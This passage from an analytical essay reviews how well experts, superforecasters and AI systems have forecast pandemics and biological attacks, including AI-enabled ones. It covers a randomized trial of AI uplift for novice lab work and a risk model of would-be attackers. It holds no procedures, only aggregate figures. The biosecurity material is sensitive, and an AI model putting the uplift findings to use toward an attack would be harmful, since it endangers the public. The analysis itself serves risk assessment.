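The 2022 tournament produced a forecast with a date, though it covers every disease and the forecast period has not ended. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The 2009 influenza, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and COVID-19 all passed that mark in the 15 years before the tournament. At that rate, there would be one or two more by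 2030, so the forecast is close to the historical rate.

### Forecasts of a deliberate outbreak

The base rate for deliberate outbreaks is much lower. Williams notes that no terrorist group is suspected of ever killing 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and that only one government, Japan's, did so in the 20th century, in attacks on China during the Second World War.

Specialists have nevertheless given high probabilities for a large biological attack. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, published in *Science*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 experts how likely such an attack was within ten years. The answers averaged 57.5% but varied widely. The ten years ended in 2025 at the latest, and investigators have not identified a biological attack in that time that made 100 or more people ill.

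If no such attack occurred, the average forecast has a Brier score of 0.33, worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. An observer who began with equal confidence in this forecast and a rival forecast of 5% should now have 31% confidence in this one. The Lugar panel's average forecast for a major biological attack by 2015 was lower, at 32.6%, so a decade without one did not make the next group of experts less worried. However, only the Lugar question required numerous deaths.

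In 1984 a religious group in Oregon infected 751 people with salmonella, and nobody died. If that counts as a large attack, one such attack in about 30 years gives a base rate of 28% a decade, half the experts' estimate.

Metaculus users were less alarmed than the experts, but their forecasts also look high. In Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), 81 forecasters gave a 32% chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020. On a second Metaculus question, 91 forecasters gave a 29% chance that a terrorist group would reportedly obtain a viable sample of a biological weapon. Both questions resolved "No". On a later question in the series, the community gave a 15% chance of a devastating bioterror attack by 2025, and no such attack happened. These questions overlap, so they shouldn't count as three independent misses.

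### The Rees and Pinker bet

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, $400 that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months. The six months had to begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. At equal stakes, someone who cares only about the money should bet as Rees did only if they think the event is more likely than not.

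The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's reasoning that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Rees worried about "individual weirdos" as well as organized terrorists. He may have been right about how many people had the ability, since Righetti's model gives a figure of about 89,000 even without AI, but no known attack came close to a million casualties.

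COVID-19 then met the bet's terms on size and date. By Ridley's count, it caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. Both men agreed that Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but they had set no rule for deciding whether it had. In *Betting men*, a 2024 letter, Pinker explained that neither of them had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous". The New Statesman introduced an article by Rees in June 2021 by asking whether it was time to decide the bet.

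In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet by the rule in a Metaculus question by the user Tamay. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The question resolved "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

Ridley, who favors the laboratory-leak theory, had complained beforehand that most of the agencies would never state a view, whatever the evidence. His objection has some merit even if the virus came from animals, because the rule depended on what officials were willing to say in public. But a different rule might not have helped Rees either. A separate Metaculus question on whether most US intelligence organizations would back the laboratory-leak theory by 2025 also resolved "No".

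Just before Pinker won the bet, he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak. But *Open Thread 446*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that superforecasters still favored a natural origin, at about the same rate as two years earlier.

The choice of rule greatly affects a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had given Rees's event a 5% chance. Under the rule the two men adopted, that forecast has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025. If a grader instead weighs the two possible outcomes by Pinker's 60%, the expected score is 0.54, which is very poor. Even then, the event would have been an accident, so Rees could have won without anyone having misused biology. The bet therefore did not specifically test warnings about deliberate attacks.

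The tournament handled disputed origins better. For its question on laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, a panel of experts will estimate the probability that each outbreak came from a laboratory. If the panel says 30%, the outbreak will count as 0.3 of an event. The count still depends on expert opinion, but it reflects the experts' uncertainty.

### What the 2022 tournament predicted

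The tournament's median forecasts on laboratory escapes, biological weapons and engineered pathogens were as follows. Forecasts given as fractions of an event are expected numbers of events, not probabilities.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill over 1,000, by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
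| Attacks by governments that kill over 1,000, by 2050 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill over 100,000, by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attacks by governments that kill over 100,000, by 2050 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity in five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |

The experts expected non-state groups to carry out two attacks by 2050 of a kind that had never happened. If such attacks occur at random at that average rate, the chance of an attack is about 7% in any given year, and the chance of at least one by 2050 is 86%. There would still be a 75% chance of no attack in four years, so it would take many more years without one to provide strong evidence against the forecast.

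Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million or more by 2100. These answers could be consistent, since the outbreak might come after 2050 or start by accident. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route the other questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a disaster could happen.

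The expert group was also small, starting with 14 people, eight of them graduate students. Only seven completed the final survey, which produced the forecasts of 10% of humanity dying. The organizers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, so Williams cautions that the experts don't represent the field.

Many forecasters doubted that governments or terrorists would want such weapons, which are costly and hard to aim, when guns and explosives are available. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* makes a related criticism of earlier warnings, arguing that policymakers treated mass-casualty bioterrorism as imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be or what they wanted. Forecasters who disagreed with the doubters pointed out that a group might want either to threaten indiscriminate harm as a deterrent or to kill everyone.

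### Why the date and size are harder to predict

It is fairly easy to predict that a pandemic will happen eventually. If the chance is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 92%. But someone who knew that the yearly chance was exactly 5% could say with 80% confidence only that the next pandemic would start between about 2 and 45 years from now. The gaps between the last five pandemics were 39, 11, 41 and 11 years. More expertise on influenza would not have narrowed the 2-to-45-year range much, unless it revealed which virus was about to start spreading between people.

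Death tolls are hard to predict because epidemics grow exponentially. Between March 22 and 29, 2020, confirmed American cases doubled about every 3.4 days. A forecast that assumed doubling every five days would have been too low by a little over a third after one week and, if those rates had continued, by a factor of seven after a month.

People also change their behavior and governments change their policies as an epidemic grows. In late April 2020, McAndrew and Reich's experts predicted that Georgia would have 1,044 new cases a day by mid-May if the state loosened its restrictions, and 487 if it didn't. By these estimates, one political decision could double the number forecasters were trying to predict.

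Experts' estimates were too high for Ebola and too low for COVID-19, so shifting them all in one direction can't fix these errors. Wider ranges would help. Averaging many experts' probabilities would also help, because the average reflects disagreement between experts, which a single expert's range leaves out.

The past frequency of natural pandemics is some guide to their future frequency, because they have occurred for centuries without anyone deciding to start them. We lack comparable evidence about deliberate outbreaks. Their frequency depends on whether a few capable people choose to cause one, and virologists have no special knowledge of that.

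## Domain experts, trained forecasters and simple rules compared

Specialists made most of the failed predictions of catastrophic attacks, but they are also the people officials and reporters usually ask. To find out whom to believe, researchers have to give different kinds of forecasters the same questions and compare their scores.

### Political experts and volunteers

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking 284 political experts to estimate the probabilities of events over the next one, three or five years, some in their own fields and some outside them. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls the project the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise.

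Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts in an earlier study struggled to beat people from other fields, or a simple extrapolation of base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. The study did not find that experts did no better than random guessing, though some reviewers implied that it did.

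In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked about events up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This is consistent with Lugar's specialists expecting far too many new nuclear states, because someone can know that Pakistan is more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons and still overestimate how many countries will do so. The long-range study was small and rushed, so it is weak evidence either way.

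The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a much larger test from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters in its tournaments answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Tetlock, recruited volunteers and won. It randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, and gave some of them an hour of training in subjects such as base rates. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, and they generally stayed ahead in later years.

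Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, by 1,832 people on 380 questions. Untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.189, trained groups 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093. Since the project assigned training and teamwork at random, the gap between the first two scores is good evidence that these methods help. But the forecasts came an average of only 76 days before their questions closed, so the tournament provides little evidence about who can forecast an attack ten years away.

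Intelligence analysts may do better than Tetlock's experts did. Friedman and colleagues cite Mandel and Barnes's (2014) large study of Canadian intelligence reports, which found that the forecasts were surprisingly well calibrated. Most professional analysts are trained and work closely with colleagues, which also helped the volunteers. Both findings can be true, because forecasters can be well calibrated just by giving every event its base rate, and Tetlock's experts struggled to beat the base rate.

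### What rounding costs

Kent's colleagues objected that numbers gave intelligence estimates a bogus precision. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding the volunteers' forecasts to the midpoints of wider categories and scoring them again. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became after rounding.

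| | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were close to zero. If an event doesn't happen, rounding a 1% forecast to 25% raises its Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high but still fairly good. Narrower categories at the ends of the scale avoid most of this loss. The official American wording from 2015 has separate terms for chances of up to 5% and of at least 95%, and rounding to its categories made superforecasters' scores only 6% worse.

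In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Jeffrey Friedman told the Early Warning Project that precision helped most with very small probabilities. This is clearly true of superforecasters. Rounding their forecasts below about 14% to one of seven categories made their scores 86% worse on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. The results for forecasters as a whole were mixed. Rounding their lowest forecasts made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, and it improved both the average and median log scores. Many of these forecasters had apparently said 0% or 1% when they should have given a higher number. So the difference between a 2% and a 5% forecast is probably informative when it comes from a superforecaster, but may not be when it comes from an ordinary forecaster.

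People don't seem to need a talent for numbers to benefit from precision. Training, teamwork and practice predicted whose forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded. Education and numeracy did not, once the researchers controlled for forecasters' overall accuracy, so Kent's "poets" could probably have learned to use percentages.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy results in 2025. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI.

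Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

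The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumes no change will score well on catastrophic attacks in every year without one, but it will miss every attack. Finley could likewise have improved his score by never forecasting a tornado. The result is a good reason to doubt that individual forecasters predict much better than a simple trend, but it doesn't justify planning as if attacks won't happen.

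Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

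| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. A single surprise would multiply the odds in the experts' favor by two to four, compared with about 65 if the outcomes were independent.

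The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Both groups underestimated how much green hydrogen would cost in 2024. The experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

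This gives some reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, but much less reason to prefer their forecasts of whether someone will use those systems to kill people, because that depends on attackers as well as technology.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organizers couldn't use accuracy to tell whose long-run forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to. These results give no grounds for dismissing either the most or the least worried participants as bad forecasters.

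### Why people overestimate rare threats

Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys political scientists about American democracy, has one of the better records of forecasts of bad events. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* checks the forecasts for 69 events, such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people. Experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, and 22% happened. Many of the outcomes were linked, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent tests would, but experts were too pessimistic in all four surveys.

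One cause of overestimates is that errors near zero are mostly upward. Suppose nine people say that an attack has a 1% chance and a tenth person mistakenly says 30%. The average is 3.9%, and no downward error could cancel this mistake, because nobody can say less than 0%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe this effect and a second one, in which people who feel they lack information move their answers toward 50%. Both effects push forecasts toward the middle of the scale, making small probabilities too high and large ones too low.

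Compression can't explain all of the pessimism that Little found. It should barely change forecasts near 50%, but events to which experts gave a 40 to 50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time.

Vivid scenarios may lead experts to overestimate an event's probability. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. The first event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely, but the invasion made the story easier to imagine. Descriptions of terrorist attacks usually contain similar details, each of which should make the event less likely.

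Analysts can also overestimate a risk by listing many paths to it. If they think of 20 ways for an attack to happen and give each a 1% chance because 1% feels small, the combined chance is about 18% if the paths are independent. If the true chance of each is 0.05%, the combined chance is about 1%. Adding the 1% estimates together, a shortcut that Tetlock and colleagues expect from less skilled forecasters, gives an even higher total of 20%.

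There is less evidence that this error is common. According to Tetlock and colleagues, people more often underestimate how quickly risk builds up over time. In the 2022 tournament, the biorisk experts' total estimate for engineered pathogens was much higher than seemed consistent with their forecasts of attacks, so they probably did not reach it by adding up estimates for separate paths.

The choice of experts also affects accuracy. In Little's data, the experts who rated American democracy lowest made the most pessimistic forecasts, which were only slightly better than saying 50% every time. Experts who had answered only one or two surveys were also more pessimistic and less accurate than those who had answered ten or more. A panel that attracts worried people for a single survey will therefore tend to overestimate the danger. Knowledge of the subject helped, but even specialists in American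 politics overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points.

The last suspected cause is that forecasters expect more blame for missing an attack than for a false alarm. The scientists convicted after the L'Aquila earthquake were tried over a failure to warn, and it is hard to think of anyone prosecuted for predicting a disaster that never came. That expectation would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk, as would a scoring rule that gave more weight to years with an attack.

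Tetlock and colleagues also hypothesize that experts have career incentives to make their subject seem important, but that careful experts know too many false alarms will hurt their credibility. In the researchers' own long-range data, specialists still beat generalists on nuclear weapons, so any such incentive did not cancel out what the specialists knew.

### Why people underestimate change

Superforecasters can be too slow to expect something new because they usually start from how often similar events have happened. This works well while conditions stay roughly the same, but the quality of language models changed, which is probably why superforecasters did worse than AI experts at forecasting AI. Base rates of terrorism could mislead forecasters in the same way if AI gives attackers skills they used to lack.

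A short record can also make a real danger look negligible, because someone who relies only on a few years without an incident will estimate the risk at zero. Forecasters of rare events such as nuclear terrorism get few chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas the modelers who forecast weekly COVID-19 cases improved after they began getting regular feedback.

Chris Adams, an analyst interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, therefore prefers questions about measurable trends, such as the number of registered drones, to questions about whether a drone attack will happen. Questions about trends provide more feedback, but they help forecast attacks only if the trend is related to the danger.

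### What averaging and recalibration can repair

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Recalibration can, if there are enough past forecasts to measure the bias. Han and Budescu describe a common formula, which turns a stated probability p into

p* = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is above 1, the formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which undoes compression. With γ = 2, a forecast of 30% becomes 16%, 70% becomes 84%, and 50% stays the same. A fuller version multiplies p^γ by another constant, in both places where it appears, to shift every forecast up or down, which is the kind of correction pessimistic experts need. The best values for both constants come from past forecasts whose outcomes are known. In the IARPA tournament, the best γ for combined forecasts was usually above 1, and experts' forecasts needed less adjustment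 than other people's.

Little tried both repairs on the Bright Line Watch forecasts, using a more flexible curve:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 |
| Median forecasts | 0.17 |
| Individual forecasts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median forecasts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

Someone who gave every event a 22% chance, the base rate, would have scored 0.17. The unadjusted median did no better, although nobody knew the base rate beforehand. Yet the experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%. The adjustment worked well because the experts could make this distinction but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. It may work less well on new events, since Little seems to have fitted and tested it on the same 69 events.

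The adjustments can be large. One lowered the forecast probability that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. Bright Line Watch now publishes adjusted forecasts next to the raw ones, as in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which also includes forecasts by three AI systems.

For catastrophic attacks, there are hardly any past outcomes from which to estimate γ, and its value greatly changes the result. A 3% forecast becomes 0.5% with γ = 1.5 and 0.1% with γ = 2. An analyst could borrow a value from questions about elections or coups, but would have no good way to check that experts make the same errors about biological attacks.

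Getting accurate small probabilities in the first place would be better. The tournament's organizers listed this as a research aim in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and were still promising new methods when they published the accuracy results. The newest evidence comes from AI forecasters, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions about rare events.

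### AI forecasters

By mid-2026, AI systems were roughly as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points, small enough to be due to chance, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

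Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had acknowledged this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the benchmark showed both people and AI systems a market price for each market question, taken from ten days before the forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a forecaster could do well on those by staying close to the price. This problem matters more for rare events, because a forecaster can't use that approach for an attack that no market has priced.

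In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds to test forecasts of rare events. In one test they took 15 cities from an open-source version of the computer game SimCity, paused each one twice, and ran it forward 1,000 times from each pause. If a disaster occurred in 20 of the 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 2%. They gave 24 AI models a written report on each city and asked for forecasts.

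Every model overestimated the rare events. On 940 questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. Always answering 5% would have beaten every model, though it would require knowing that all the events were rare. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the questions. The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best systems of 2026 may do better.

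Part of the error comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected rare events by looking at the 1,000 runs, but the models were given only the report. A model that couldn't tell a safe city from a dangerous one would reasonably give both a medium probability, which would be too high for the safe one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that parity on ordinary questions extends to catastrophes. It also suggests that overestimates can arise without fear of blame, since the models have no careers to protect, although they may have learned to overestimate from human writing.

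But the models underestimated how large outcomes would become. Outcomes should exceed a 75th-percentile forecast no more than 25% of the time. In a simulated strategy game, they exceeded the models' forecasts 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. In real measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, case counts 20 weeks ahead did so 82% of the time. An AI forecaster could therefore overestimate the chance that an epidemic starts and underestimate how many people it will infect.

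## Forecasts of AI-enabled biological attack and their record so far

For AI to bring about a deliberate epidemic, an AI system would have to provide accurate information about the relevant biology and make somebody better at laboratory work. That person would then have to attempt an attack and succeed. Researchers have often tested how well AI systems answer biology questions, and they have run one large trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. No experiment can show whether anyone will attempt an attack, so forecasts of that still rest on judgment.

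### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known warning with a timeframe when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study of whether AI could help with the hardest steps in misusing biology. He said the systems of the time could help with some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, giving many more people "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack".

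Amodei predicted a capability rather than an attack, and only for a world without safeguards, so the lack of an attack by July 2026 doesn't count against him. His spoken version came closer to predicting attacks. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him warning of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and the quoted passage doesn't mention safeguards.

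Nobody can score either version, because "substantial risk" could mean 20% or 80%, like the "serious possibility" that Kent's colleagues disagreed about. Later warnings from AI companies were vaguer about timing. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but "on the cusp" sets no deadline.

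### A capability that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports numerical forecasts from a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change it. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

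Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. That was less than two years after Amodei's testimony, so on this test his timeline was much more accurate than the experts'. Experts and superforecasters made a similar error in the 2022 tournament, where they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

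Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert should now put the annual risk at 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate. But the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters after August 2025, when o3's result was known, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. The question in this later survey was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

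Safeguards may explain the difference. In one scenario from the first survey, AI lets half of non-experts make a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasters who expected similar safeguards in 2028 could keep their estimates near 0.3% without being inconsistent.

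Another possibility is that the 1.5% was too high. Respondents were asked to imagine an alarming test result and then estimate the risk, which may have made the result seem more important than it did once it was familiar. The two panels were different, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

These figures all cover accidents as well as attacks. The second survey explicitly included accidents, and the first covered any epidemic that people caused, which would include COVID-19 if it came from a laboratory.

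### The trial that surprised the forecasters

An AI model that answers virologists' questions correctly may still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

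The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no scientific instruction. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the study's main measure.

Before the trial's results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. The table shows their median forecasts, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the success rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when choosing the trial's size.

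| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the internet group's success rate was close, but they expected AI to double that rate. The virologists greatly overestimated both groups' success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to multiply success by only 1.3, the smallest relative effect in the table. Only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

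Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was still large enough to show that the forecasts were wrong. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, that probability would have been about 0.4%.

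There were also signs that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In growing human cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes no benefit, and the estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

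### How the result changed estimates of the risk

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked again about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change is reasonable, because the trial tested only whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work and provided no evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic. The forecasters also disagreed with one another far more than they changed their own estimates. In the first survey, a quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, but their estimates were nearly as spread out as the whole group's, so accuracy about the trial didn't help identify whose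 estimate of the risk to trust.

The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought this unlikely, and their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts assume slow progress and may well be too low, since experts have badly underestimated AI before.

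### Was it the hands or the advice?

Some people took the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks.

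That task began with choosing the right materials and method, which requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task, implying a 21% success rate in the lab. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate in the lab could have been 41% (12 of 29).

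According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had received good advice and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who overcame bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, the result for mid-2025 models is a poor guide to what late-2026 models could do.

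The trial is therefore a useful but incomplete check on Amodei's forecast. It took place almost exactly two years after his testimony and used models without their safety filters, which roughly matches his condition about guardrails. AI clearly had not filled in all the missing pieces for beginners by then. His three-year deadline passed in July 2026, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. He was right that AI's knowledge of biology would advance quickly, but nobody has shown that AI reached the full capability he described by his deadline.

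Trials like this are slow. Righetti, who helped run this one, wrote in a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposed repeating such trials about every six months. He also said that this one covered only beginners, and that trials of whether AI helps teams of experts will be much harder to run.

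Other studies suggest that AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many.

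Transformer also reported that the institute's internal studies had found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because success with AI doesn't by itself show that AI improved their chances. Five people in Active Site's internet group completed all the core tasks without AI.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti's model of deliberate epidemics is the most detailed attempt to convert a capability into a probability of attack. It has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

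The table shows the inputs that change with AI. The AI figures assume that another 10% of science and technology graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help design a workable plan.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
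| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

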